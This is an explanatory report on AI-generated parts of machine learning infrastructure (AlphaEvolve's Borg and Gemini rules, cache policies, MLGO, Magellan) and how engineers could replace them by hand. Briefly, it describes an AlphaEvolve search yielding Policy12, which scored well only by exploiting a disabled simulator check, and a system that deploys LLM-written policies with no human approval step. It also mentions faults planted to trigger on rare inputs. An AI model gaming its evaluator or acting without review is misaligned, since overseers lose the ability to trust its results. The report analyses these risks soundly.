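# AI-generated components in machine learning infrastructure and whether humans could replace them by hand

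## The layers of the infrastructure and what replacing a part by hand means

Machine learning infrastructure is the software and hardware on which companies train and run AI models. It includes compilers, low-level numerical programs, the systems that distribute work across thousands of machines, and the chips. Engineers long wrote and tuned these parts with conventional tools, but AI systems now produce some of them. An AI-generated component is a part of the infrastructure whose code, weights or geometry an AI system produced or substantially altered. It becomes untrusted when engineers stop relying on it because they found a defect, suspect tampering or doubt the AI that made it. They then need to replace it, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the component's layer.

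### One matrix multiplication, from source line to circuit

Matrix multiplication is a convenient operation to trace through the layers, because a typical language model spends most of its GPU time on it. In PyTorch and JAX, two Python frameworks for building models, a researcher writes it as `a @ b`. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, which documents a compiler that JAX uses, gives the example of a function that multiplies a 1024-by-512 matrix by a 512-by-2048 matrix, scales the product by 0.125 and flips its sign. The multiplication alone takes about 1.07 billion multiply-and-add steps, and the Python line doesn't specify how a GPU should carry them out.

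The compiler, XLA, works that out. It first translates the function into an intermediate representation (IR), the form a program takes inside a compiler, between source code and machine code. Here the IR is a short list of instructions: convert the first matrix to the number format of the second, multiply, scale and negate. The list then goes through a series of compiler passes, each of which analyses or rewrites one aspect of the program. One pass divides the work among devices, and another sets the layout of each matrix in memory. According to OpenXLA, the most important optimisation is fusion, which merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results stay in fast memory on the chip instead of moving to the GPU's main memory and back. In this example, fusion turns the whole function into a single operation.

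For each operation that remains, XLA either calls a ready-made routine from a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS or generates new code. Either way, the GPU runs a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or other accelerator. Kernels are specific to their hardware. In a post about KernelEvolve, its system for writing kernels with AI, Meta warns that a kernel that is fast on one platform may be slow on another or fail altogether.

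A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads. The group loads a slice of each input into fast memory, multiplies the slices, adds the result to a running total and repeats this with the next slices until the tile is complete. NVIDIA's H100 GPU spreads the tiles across 132 processors, each with tensor cores, which are units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Tile size strongly affects speed. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, one programmer's worklog, a kernel with tiles of 128 by 128 ran at 498 trillion operations per second. Doubling one side of the tile cut that to 123 trillion, because each thread ran out of registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. Splitting each of these larger tiles between two groups of threads raised the speed to 610 trillion.

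In a data centre, a cluster scheduler decides which machine runs the kernel. It assigns each job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. Google's scheduler, Borg, ranks the suitable machines with a heuristic, a rule that picks a good option quickly without proof that it is the best. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that poor choices strand resources. For example, a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use.

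The chip sits below all the software. Engineers describe its arithmetic circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what a circuit does in each clock cycle and is usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog. Synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates, and placement sets where each circuit block sits on the chip. At tape-out, the company releases the finished design to the factory, and after that nobody can change much about the circuit.

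### The propose-and-score loop

The same procedure produces most AI-generated components at each of these layers. Engineers supply a working version of the part, which may be crude, and an evaluator, an automatic test that scores each candidate. A model proposes a change, the evaluator runs the changed version and returns one or more scores, and a database stores the result. The controlling program then gives the model an earlier candidate from the database, along with its scores and some other past attempts, and requests another change. The database favours high-scoring candidates but keeps some variety, because a search that only refines its current best candidate tends to get stuck. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent that Novikov and colleagues present, runs this loop using large language models (LLMs) to propose the changes.

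The loop is older than LLMs. In the 1980s, researchers already had programs that searched for a faster version of a piece of code by enumerating alternatives, and genetic programming varied a pool of programs with handwritten mutation rules. Reinforcement learning instead uses the score to adjust the weights of the neural network that makes the proposals, so that high-scoring proposals become more likely.

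Ordinary compilers contain a simpler version that involves no learning. When TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, reaches `a @ b`, it collects candidate kernels from several code generators and libraries, times them on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend* (a GEMM is a general matrix multiplication) describes one source that can supply hundreds of candidates for a single problem. A formula that estimates their speed narrows these to five before any timing starts.

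TorchInductor's candidates come from templates and libraries that engineers maintain. Each is already supposed to be a valid matrix multiplication, so the timing run only has to find the fastest. An LLM that writes code freely can produce something fast but wrong, so the evaluator also has to catch errors. Meta's system therefore compares every candidate kernel with a reference implementation, a slow, readable program that defines a component's correct output. The results depend on how good that comparison is, because the loop selects only for what the evaluator measures. Novikov and colleagues also let an LLM grade qualities that are hard to test, such as a program's simplicity. This is convenient and sensible while everyone trusts the LLM, but a team that had stopped trusting it would have to discard those grades too.

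Engineers who lose confidence in the AI still have the evaluator and the starting version, which people normally provide and which don't need the AI to run. If someone has kept both up to date as the surrounding system changed, the team can use the evaluator to test any substitute, beginning with the starting version.

### Code, weights and geometry

An AI-generated component that goes into service can be readable code, learned weights or physical geometry. Engineers can read a scheduling rule or a kernel line by line, edit it and have a colleague review it, even if a dense kernel takes days to follow. They can test, retrain or switch off a neural network that guides a compiler's decisions, but they cannot look for a faulty line of code in it because its weights are numbers. Systems such as AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning method for arranging the blocks of a chip, produce geometry.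 Anyone with the design files can see where each block is and measure the resulting wires, but the files do not record why a block was placed there.

This report classifies components by what engineers deploy. An LLM consists of weights, but a kernel it wrote is code that keeps working even if someone deletes the LLM. This difference mattered when Google wanted a better scheduling rule. Novikov and colleagues preferred evolved code to a deep reinforcement-learning policy partly because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

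### Functional and performance replacement

Replacing a part by hand means that engineers replace it without using the AI under suspicion. They may still use conventional tools they trust, including compilers, profilers, synthesis software and automatic tuners. A functional replacement does the same job as the original part but need not be as fast or efficient, while a performance replacement also matches the original's speed, power or area.

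Matrix multiplication shows how far apart the two can lie. In a blog post for the software company Modular, Dakkak, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, start from a kernel of four lines for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. It does the job, and it runs at 0.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, so an operation that took one second would take more than five minutes. A better first attempt costs surprisingly little. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* begins with a kernel of about 50 lines, leaving out the setup code, and improves it in six steps:

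| Version of the kernel | Speed relative to cuBLAS |
|---|---|
| Basic kernel | 59.4% |
| Separate threads for loading and multiplying | 71.7% |
| Output written in small pieces | 88.1% |
| Two processors cooperating on each multiplication | 93.7% |
| Kernel stays resident and loops over tiles | 97.0% |
| Separate thread group for writing output | 100.0% |
| Tiles visited in a better order | 109.6% |

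At 59.4% of cuBLAS's speed, the multiplication takes about 1.7 times as long, which a company might well accept for a few weeks. The result in the last row is better than that of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. But these figures make replacement look somewhat easier than it is, because the guide comes from people who know the framework and the chip very well, and its benchmark covers large matrices of one shape. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* reaches 107% of cuBLAS's speed on the older H100, but says it does not aim to replace the library, which also has to perform well on small and oddly shaped matrices.

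The same worklog starts from an algorithm that another programmer had tuned for an earlier GPU, the A6000. On the H100, that algorithm runs at 4% of the speed of cuBLAS, largely because it does not use tensor cores. An old version that was once a performance replacement may therefore be only a functional one after the hardware changes.

### Machine output that engineers already accept unread

Engineers have long relied on code that no person wrote or read. Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine or assembly language and believed that an efficient program needed human inventiveness. Compilers such as the one his team built at IBM took over that work, and few programmers now look at the machine code they ship. The TorchInductor compiler generates nearly all of its kernels from scratch, according to an answer in the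 developers' forum thread *TorchInductor*. Chip designers have likewise let software place the standard cells of their circuits for decades. They check the result against timing and manufacturing rules without asking why the software put a given cell where it did.

These engineers, or colleagues they can call on, understand the tool and can rerun it. If a kernel from TorchInductor turns out to be wrong, a compiler engineer can correct the rule that produced it, then regenerate that kernel and every other kernel the rule had spoiled. The output of an LLM-driven loop is harder to reproduce. The prompts and evaluator may be on file, but the proposals came from random sampling, so a second run will probably give different code, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model in the meantime. If engineers doubt the model itself, rerunning it won't resolve the doubt, so they have to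 read the output, test it or rewrite it from scratch.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds. cuBLAS is closed source, so users outside NVIDIA can neither read nor rebuild it. They trust it because of NVIDIA's record and because many people have used it for years. People could come to trust an AI-generated component in the same way, but a good track record is weak evidence against a fault that someone planted to trigger only on a rare input.

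### Six questions to put to each component

This reference uses six questions of its own to compare components as different as a scheduling rule and a chip layout. No standard prescribes these questions.

1. Is there a specification? For matrix multiplication the specification is a line of algebra plus a tolerance, since adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the last digits. For a circuit it can be the earlier version of the circuit, and equivalence checking, a formal proof that two circuits or programs give the same output for every input, can settle whether a rewrite is faithful. A scheduling heuristic has no correct output at all, only better and worse ones.

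2. Is there a fallback, an older or simpler version that engineers can switch on at once? TorchInductor has this built in for matrix multiplication: where one source of kernels cannot handle a problem, the compiler uses the others. A fallback also has to be recent enough to be worth switching to.

3. How large is the part? Novikov and colleagues put the code that their earlier system evolved at 10 to 20 lines, and that of its successor at up to hundreds. Number counts as well as length. Meta multiplies its hardware types by its model architectures by their operators and arrives at thousands of kernel configurations, each small enough for one person to write.

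4. Who could write it? The H100 worklog depended on instructions missing from NVIDIA's C++ programming guide, and on a memory layout that the official diagrams showed incorrectly. Few programmers have that kind of knowledge. Rewriting RTL to save power or area takes highly skilled engineers months of iteration, according to Novikov and colleagues.

5. What performance is lost? The answer has to cover the whole system. A kernel at half speed hardly matters if it accounts for 1% of the running time, and it nearly doubles the bill if it accounts for most of it.

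6. Can engineers change the deployed copy? They can withdraw a scheduling rule or a kernel with an ordinary software update. A circuit stays as it is in every chip already made, so a correct replacement design helps only the next generation. For the chips already in the racks the choice is to avoid the faulty function in software, if the design permits that, or to take them out of service.

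## Scheduling and tuning rules found by AI

AlphaEvolve wrote two rules that Google runs in production. One ranks machines for incoming jobs, and the other chooses tile sizes for the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. Both are good rules to try replacing by hand first, because they are short and each took over from an existing rule.

### How AlphaEvolve rewrites a program

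An engineer first marks the part of a program that may change, using a pair of special comments. Code outside the comments stays as it is. The engineer also writes the evaluator, a function called `evaluate`. Novikov and colleagues then run the propose-and-score loop in four steps:

1. The controller draws a parent program and a few others from the database. To keep its programs varied, the database borrows two ideas from older evolutionary methods. It keeps the best program of each of several kinds (short and long ones, for instance), and it develops several populations side by side.

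2. To these programs and their scores, the controller adds the engineer's instructions and any background material, such as a research paper. It varies some of the prompt's wording at random to get more varied answers.

3. An LLM replies with edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to find and gives the lines that should replace them. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large volume of proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

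4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small, cheap tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones. The search needs thousands of proposals, where an earlier system needed millions, so engineers can afford around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

The LLM alone would do much worse. When Novikov and colleagues gave it the same initial program every time, instead of successful earlier attempts, its results on two mathematical problems were significantly worse.

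Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to all customers in July 2026. Customers run the evaluator themselves, wherever they like (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

### The rule that ranks machines for Borg

Once Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, has found the machines that can run a job, it picks the one with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The heuristic that computes the score receives only four numbers: the CPU and memory that the job requires, and the CPU and memory that the machine has free. Novikov and colleagues print the function that AlphaEvolve found, which comes down to one formula:

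score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m is the same fraction for memory. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

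The job goes to the machine with 16 CPUs and 64 GB free. The machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB comes last because the job would take half of its CPUs but only an eighth of its memory. A second job of the same kind would use up the CPUs and leave 48 GB of memory idle. The terms m/c and c/m penalise this mismatch. Their sum is 2 when the job takes equal fractions of both resources, and it rises as the fractions become less equal.

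The terms c and m add a milder penalty for using a large share of a machine's free resources, so the emptier of two well-matched machines ranks higher. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so this penalty is at most 2. A machine where one fraction is four times the other therefore ranks below every perfectly matched machine, no matter how full the matched machine is.

A lopsided machine can still be the best choice. If the next job needs 1 CPU and 16 GB, it would take a quarter of each resource on the machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB, which now scores −2.5. The machine with 16 CPUs and 64 GB scores about −4.56, and the one with 4 CPUs and 16 GB scores −5.5. In effect, the rule favors machines whose free CPU and memory are in the same proportion as the job's requirements.

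The reason for preferring emptier machines is less obvious. An engineer might well try filling the fullest machines first, to keep others free for large jobs. The preference came from a search on Google's own workloads and may not suit a company with a different mix of jobs.

The search started from the heuristic that Borg was already using. Google scored candidates by running them in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The team then tested the best candidate on recent data that the search had not used, to guard against a rule that only fit the quirks of the old snapshots. The new heuristic beat the one in production, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet.

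Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues. The held-out test and the fleet measurements are unusually good evidence for an AI-generated component, although both rest on internal data that outsiders cannot check.

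### Why a bad score cannot break a job

Novikov and colleagues call Borg's decisions under the new rule "effectively correct by construction". The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already approved for the job, so even a nonsensical score can't put a job on a machine without room for it. If someone reversed the sign of the formula, Borg would favour full and badly matched machines. Each job would still fit on its machine, but stranded capacity would rise and Google would need more hardware for the same work.

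This protection covers the choice of machine but not every software failure. As printed, the function divides by zero if a job requests no CPU or no memory, though Borg may handle such jobs elsewhere. A reviewer can spot this problem in a minute because the function is only a few lines of arithmetic.

Google preferred this code to a deep reinforcement-learning policy partly for its readability and performance. Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved code performed better, but they give no figures for the comparison.

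### The rule that sets tile sizes for Gemini

A matrix multiplication kernel needs to know the height and width of each output tile and the depth of the input slices it processes at a time. Larger tiles allow more reuse of data in fast memory, but they may not fit there. The best choice depends on the shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles well, the memory neighbouring operations need, any operations fused into the kernel, and compiler details.

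Engineers could make this choice with an autotuner or a handwritten heuristic. An autotuner can time many options on the chip, but it has to start again whenever a matrix changes shape, which interrupts researchers' work. A heuristic covers every shape, but writing one requires a deep understanding of the kernel and the hardware.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write such a heuristic for an important kernel in Gemini's training. They collected the matrix shapes that people had used with the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each candidate on actual TPUs, Google's AI chips, rather than in a simulator. The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed heuristic did, and it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google put it into production. These figures suggest that the kernel had accounted for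 only about 5% of training time.

This rule is also correct by construction. It chooses how to divide the multiplication without changing the mathematics, so a bad choice makes the kernel slow or requires more memory than the chip has. Different tile sizes can change the last digits of the result, but this also happens when a person picks them.

Google's accounts differ on how much work AlphaEvolve saved. The white paper compares days of automated experiments with "several months of dedicated engineering effort", while Novikov and colleagues, in the blog post that announced the system, compare them with weeks of expert effort. The difference is large for a team planning to write the next heuristic by hand, and Google has published no log of hours that would show which estimate is right.

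### Google's 2026 claims about databases and caches

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had also improved a rule in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree. *Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space* (Sarkar, Staratzis and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a tree takes in new data quickly by appending it, then periodically reorganises its data into levels of exponentially increasing capacity. This reorganising, called compaction, writes the same data to storage again, so one user request can cause several writes. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write. Google says the new compaction heuristics reduced it by 20%.

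The announcement includes neither the code nor the test behind this figure. Sarkar and colleagues point out that compaction also affects lookup speed, the space the database occupies and deletion performance. A rule could reduce writes by compacting less often but make lookups slower, and Google does not report how those other measures changed. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius repeat the 20% figure but attribute it to Google DeepMind, so the company is still the only source for it.

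According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had taken people months. A cache replacement policy determines which data a processor removes from a full cache to make room for new data. Google's announcement doesn't describe the method, but its wording closely matches that of *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. They used AlphaEvolve to write policies for ChampSim, a processor simulator, and scored each policy by the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

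One two-day search by AlphaEvolve produced a cache policy that ran 8.2% faster than the simple rule of removing the least recently used data. SHiP, the best earlier design on these workloads, was 2.9% faster than that rule. AlphaEvolve started from the code of a more elaborate policy, Mockingjay, and removed its main components. The result resembled SHiP but learned sooner, because it updates its prediction at every access. SHiP waits until data leaves the cache to record whether a program used that data again.

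This is weaker evidence than Google has for the Borg rule. The search and the final test used the same 11 workloads, although the final test ran more instructions from each. The follow-up paper *ArchAgent v2* (2026) confirms that the policies are C++ models for ChampSim, so hardware engineers would still have to turn them into circuits. Google does not claim in its announcement that any chip uses one. Outsiders can at least study the ideas, because Gupta and colleagues explain the mechanisms and print excerpts of the code.

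Their project also produced an invalid policy, Policy12, which appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% on a standard benchmark. It sent some writes past the cache, which ChampSim does not support, and those writes were lost. The simulator contained a check against this, but the compiler had removed it when the team built ChampSim for speed. The simulated processor ran faster because it no longer had to write the data to memory, and nothing in the simulator tested whether programs still computed the right results. A real cache that lost writes would corrupt data, whereas a misleading evaluator only reduces efficiency when a rule just ranks approved options.

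### Policies that an LLM rewrites while they run

The rules for Borg and Gemini stay the same until an engineer replaces them. By contrast, *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which an LLM keeps rewriting the scheduling policy as traffic changes. The system serves language models to users from a cluster of GPUs.

The policy has two functions. One determines when the cluster needs a new plan, and the other produces the plan, which assigns requests and GPUs to models and divides each model among its GPUs. The cluster keeps working under the old plan while it computes the new one, then slows down while it moves model weights and other data. The best balance between these delays and the benefit of a new plan depends on the traffic. In one test, a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of the cluster's throughput when bursts arrived, and a policy tuned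 for bursts lost 35% in steady periods.

Autopoiesis deals with this by recording recent traffic and passing it to a separate process, which runs a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. A simulator replays the traffic for each candidate policy and estimates how long the cluster would take to handle it. When a candidate beats the current policy, the process saves the new code to a shared location, and the live system loads it at its next check. In the tests, a search settled on a policy in less than ten minutes.

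Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 34% over three existing serving systems, and 53% in the best case. These gains are much larger than those Google reports for Borg, but the tests somewhat favored the new system. The researchers added artificial fluctuations to the traffic, as is common in such tests, and an adaptive policy helps most when traffic fluctuates.

The speed of replacement makes the code hard to trust. One rewrite every ten minutes would make 144 versions a day. The system stops candidates that run too long and discards those that crash or score badly, but the published design has no step in which a person approves the winner. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM can write a policy that runs but is wrong. An operator could archive every version for later investigation, but by the time a reviewer had finished checking one, the cluster would probably be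 running another. A flaw in the simulator could also affect every version.

Engineers can still switch off the rewriting process and install a conventional fixed policy, but the study's comparisons suggest that the work would take longer. The better conventional choice for volatile traffic was a quick policy that replanned at every change, and it took 12% longer than the evolved code. For stable traffic, the better choice was a thorough policy that planned only once, which took 19% longer. The quick policy took 49% longer than the evolved code when traffic was stable, so the team would need to know its traffic before choosing.

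### Testing the claim that man-made heuristics are dead

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should give up on heuristics that work everywhere, define the goal, and let an LLM search for a new rule for each workload. The paper comes close to claiming that AI-written rules are far better than anything people write. If that were true, falling back on older rules would always hurt performance badly.

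Their main experiment concerns caches that keep copies of frequently requested objects and must delete some when they fill up. A small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote functions that give each object a priority, and the cache deleted the object with the lowest priority. The researchers ran eight searches, each of which chose the best of 500 candidate functions using a record of real storage traffic from a single source. They then compared the winners with 14 existing algorithms.

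Every winner matched or beat all 14 existing algorithms on the traffic that had guided its search. This test favoured the winners, because each search had selected its winner for this result. Results were mixed on the other records in the same collections. The most successful generated rule beat all the existing algorithms on 64% of the records in its collection, and the least successful did so on 14%. GDSF, a rule that Cherkasova published at Hewlett-Packard in 1998, had the best average in both collections.

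So the title is too strong, at least for a team that wants one dependable fallback. Dwivedula and colleagues could fairly reply that they weren't looking for the best average rule, and that the eight searches cost only about $7 in model fees. If an operator could always pick the best algorithm for each record, including the generated rules among the options would improve the result by a further 2%. But the operator would first have to recognise which kind of traffic it had and notice when that changed, which the researchers list among their open questions.

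A generated rule can also inherit the faults of its starting point. In *Agentic Architect* (2026), an AI-evolved version of Mockingjay beat the original by about 0.5% across a range of processor workloads. Both versions did much worse on Google workloads that the search had not used, where the evolved one recovered only about 1.2%. When Gupta and colleagues tested the original Mockingjay on Google's workloads with several processor cores, it ran 9.5% slower than the simple least-recently-used rule, even though it had been the best published policy on the standard benchmark. SHiP, another handmade policy, did well on the same workloads. Engineers who keep a handmade policy as a fallback should therefore test it on current workloads before they need it.

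### What it would take to replace these rules by hand

If Google went back to the old Borg heuristic, it would lose about 0.7% of its computing capacity, assuming the heuristic still performed as it once did. Workloads have changed since Google retired it, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller, and a simulator run would give a current estimate. Engineers who distrust AlphaEvolve could also keep the formula it found, since they can check every term themselves.

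Going back to the experts' heuristic for the Gemini kernel would add a little under a day to a 90-day training run. The team could recover some of that time by running a conventional autotuner on the most common matrix shapes. Matching the AI-written rule across all shapes would take a kernel specialist weeks or months, which is a lot of scarce labour to save 1% of training time.

Spanner is harder to judge because, without the code, nobody outside Google can say how difficult it would be to write a replacement that performs as well. Google could return to its earlier heuristics if it still has them and they suit the current database, but undoing a 20% reduction in the data written would increase it by 25%.

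Engineers can make any of these reversals without understanding why the AI's rule works. Understanding it becomes useful when they want to write their own rule that keeps the gain, or when the system changes. The Borg formula covers only CPU and memory, so if Google wanted it to account for network capacity too, someone would have to decide how to weigh a network shortage against a mismatch between CPU and memory. Reading the code is not enough to answer such questions. For example, the priority function that Dwivedula and colleagues print subtracts an object's age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and anyone can follow the arithmetic without learning why those numbers are better than others.

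Engineers can learn more about a rule by ablation, which means removing or restoring parts of it and measuring the effect. Gupta and colleagues did this for Policy31, a cache policy that AlphaEvolve took 18 days to develop and that beat Mockingjay by 0.9%. Two of its four new mechanisms together produced a gain of 0.8%. One protects frequently used data, and the other admits new data more cautiously when cache misses are frequent. The remaining two added little, so an architect rebuilding the policy by hand could start without them.

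The researchers had to do much of this analysis manually, and they expect it to remain a bottleneck. The Borg rule would take far less work to analyze because its formula has only four terms. Google's engineers could delete c and m, rerun the simulator and see how much of the 0.7% remains. If nearly all of it remains, they could write a simpler rule that only matches proportions, and they would know that the preference for emptier machines was an accident of the search.

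## Compilers and runtimes shaped or written by AI

Compilers, like schedulers, depend on heuristics, and AI systems have learned or written some of them. AI systems have also edited a compiler's output directly, and by early 2026 AI agents had written a C compiler and a deep learning runtime from scratch. Engineers can switch from an AI-made heuristic back to the handwritten one, but a program written from scratch has no earlier version, so they would have to find another program that does its job or write one themselves.

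### A neural network inside LLVM

LLVM is an open-source set of compiler components. Google builds C and C++ software with it, and XLA uses it to produce machine code. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that lets a small neural network make some of LLVM's decisions. LLVM's *Machine Learning* page lists two: whether to inline a function when the aim is a small program, and which value to remove from a register when the registers are full.

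Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Suppose the calling code takes up 400 bytes and the function 100, and the calling code grows to 480 bytes after inlining and some tidying up. If nothing else calls the function, the compiler can delete the original, and the program shrinks by 20 bytes. If other code still needs the original, the program grows by 80 bytes. Each decision also changes the code that later decisions apply to. No known method quickly finds the best combination for every large program, so compilers use a heuristic.

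LLVM's handwritten rule estimates how much code a function will add after the compiler simplifies it, then compares the estimate with a threshold, which is higher for calls that run often. In MLGO, a neural network makes the final decision on whether to inline each call. It receives 11 numbers per call, such as how many blocks of code the function contains, how many places call it and how many of the call's arguments are constants.

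Nobody knows the right answer for each call, so the network cannot learn from correct examples. Trofin and colleagues first trained it to imitate the handwritten rule. They then had it make the inlining decisions for code from a Google search application and adjusted its weights according to the size of the result:

change in weights = α × (R − B) × ∇ log π

R is the size reduction from the network's decisions, and B is the reduction from the handwritten rule on the same code. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes those decisions more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The update therefore makes the network's decisions more likely when they reduce size more than the handwritten rule does (R − B is positive), and less likely when they reduce it less. This method is called a policy gradient, and Google used a refined version of it.

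Trofin and colleagues also tried evolution strategies. This method adds random noise to the weights, compiles the code and moves the weights towards the noise that gave smaller programs. It is simpler to set up but needs far more computing:

| Training method | Hidden layers | Parallel data collection | Training time | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2 | 100 | about 12 hours | 4.95% |
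| Evolution strategies | 2 | 488 | about 60 hours | 3.74% |
| Evolution strategies | 4 | 488 | about 150 hours | 5.94% |

After training, engineers freeze the weights and build the network into the compiler. The network adds 115 KB to clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, and about 1% to compile time. It does not learn while the compiler is in use, so the same source code always produces the same program.

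The other network helps with register allocation. A processor has few registers, so the compiler sometimes has to move a value out to memory and load it again later, which slows the program down. The network picks the value to move. In *MLGO*, a blog post about the framework, Qian and Trofin (2022) report that the register allocation network let large Google applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. They also report that the inlining network reduced the size of several programs by 3% to 7%.

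According to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Google has used the inlining network in production since about 2020 on Fuchsia, one of its operating systems, and since 2022 in Chrome on Android and in part of its cloud infrastructure. Google has also used the register network in production since 2022, for Search and Bigtable, one of its databases.

### Switching the network off

LLVM still contains the handwritten inlining rule and uses it by default. Engineers must enable the network with the flag `-enable-ml-inliner`, and LLVM's *Document custom builds* (2025) describes a similar flag for register allocation. Trofin and colleagues say engineers can also return to an earlier network, or use the handwritten rule only for the file that causes trouble.

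As with the Borg rule, a bad decision cannot make the result wrong, because LLVM checks separately whether inlining is legal and ordinary compiler code does the inlining. A bad decision could still make programs larger or compilation slower, so LLVM limits how much the instruction count may grow.

Repairing the network is harder than switching it off, because Trofin and colleagues chose to give up on making its decisions understandable to people. If the network handles a program badly, engineers add that program to the training data and retrain. If that fails, they look for information missing from the network's inputs, and then call in a machine learning specialist.

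Engineers can therefore replace the network functionally by changing a flag and rebuilding. Fuchsia's C++ code, which the network made 6.3% smaller, would grow by about 6.7%. This is a nuisance on most machines, but it could be a serious problem for Google's cloud infrastructure, where Trofin mentions a boot partition of fixed size. If the software fits there only because of the network, the old rule would produce a build too large to install, and engineers would have to remove features first.

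A team that wanted to keep the savings could train a new network. The training code is public and uses no LLM. Trofin and colleagues found that one machine with 72 processor threads could train a reasonable network in less than a day. The new weights would be as unreadable as the old ones, but the team would know which code and data had produced them.

### Magellan: the inlining rule as readable code

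*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write a C++ rule for when to inline a function. An LLM writes the rule's logic but leaves its numbers, such as the maximum size of a function worth inlining, as adjustable settings. A conventional autotuner then tries different values for them.

This saves time because changing the logic requires rebuilding the compiler, while changing a setting does not. It also produces fewer invalid candidates. Over 65% were invalid when the LLM wrote logic and numbers together, compared with 13% when the autotuner set the numbers. With the autotuner, the search started from a rule that rejected every call and, in roughly five hours, cut the size of Google's search application by more than 5%.

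The evolved rule performs about as well as the neural network. Across more than ten production programs, it reduced size by an average of 8.79% compared with LLVM's handwritten rule, while the network reduced it by 8.52%. The evolved rule also stayed slightly ahead on four monthly versions of the search application. However, the network was about two years old and Google had not retrained it for the test, so the small lead does not show that evolved code is inherently better.

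Chen and colleagues print the rule in full, and most of it is easy to follow:

- It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions.
- It inlines a function with up to 150 instructions if only one place in the program uses it, because the compiler can then often delete the original.
- For most other functions it computes a weighted size. Calls and branches count as 3, memory operations and floating-point arithmetic as 2, and most other instructions as 1. It inlines the function if the total is below a threshold.
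- The threshold starts at 25. It rises by 10 for each constant argument, because constants often let the compiler simplify the copied code.

The evolved rule has 143 lines, while LLVM's handwritten one has 2,115. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because LLVM's rule has a wider scope. They do not know whether an evolved rule that had to balance size and speed would be as short.

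Readable code also lets people find mistakes, and the printed rule appears to contain one. It stores the threshold as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative. After subtracting a penalty, it takes the larger of the result and zero, apparently to keep the threshold from going negative. This check does nothing, because subtracting 5 from an unsigned zero gives about 4.3 billion. If a function has several callers and developers have marked it for small size, two penalties can bring its threshold to exactly zero. A third penalty, for an argument of the wrong type, would then make the threshold so high that the compiler would inline the function however large it was.

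The fault may never occur, because LLVM normally requires arguments to have the right type. If it did occur, the program would be larger than necessary but still correct. An engineer could fix it in one line, but an equivalent quirk in the neural network would be hard even to notice.

### How far Magellan's method reaches

Making programs faster proved harder than making them smaller. Chen and colleagues used clang as the test program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the rules, the search stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's handwritten rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from nothing, got no further than matching that rule in about a week. It beat the handwritten rule, by 0.61%, only when Chen and colleagues gave it the best rule from the Gemini 2.5 Pro search. A team that lost the improved rule could not count on a second search to find an equally good one.

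Like the generated cache rules, the speed rule contains unexplained numbers. It adds 68 to the threshold for each constant argument and 97 if the function contains vector instructions. It also works differently when the calling function has more than 9,207 instructions. The autotuner set these values, and engineers can rerun it without the LLM to check them or find new ones as the compiler changes.

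LLVM's register allocator computes a priority for each value to decide which one to process first. Magellan replaced this priority with a constant, so LLVM processes values in the order they arrive. A large search workload ran only 0.15% slower than with the elaborate handwritten priorities. Anyone could easily write this replacement by hand, but it took Magellan's search to discover that it was good enough.

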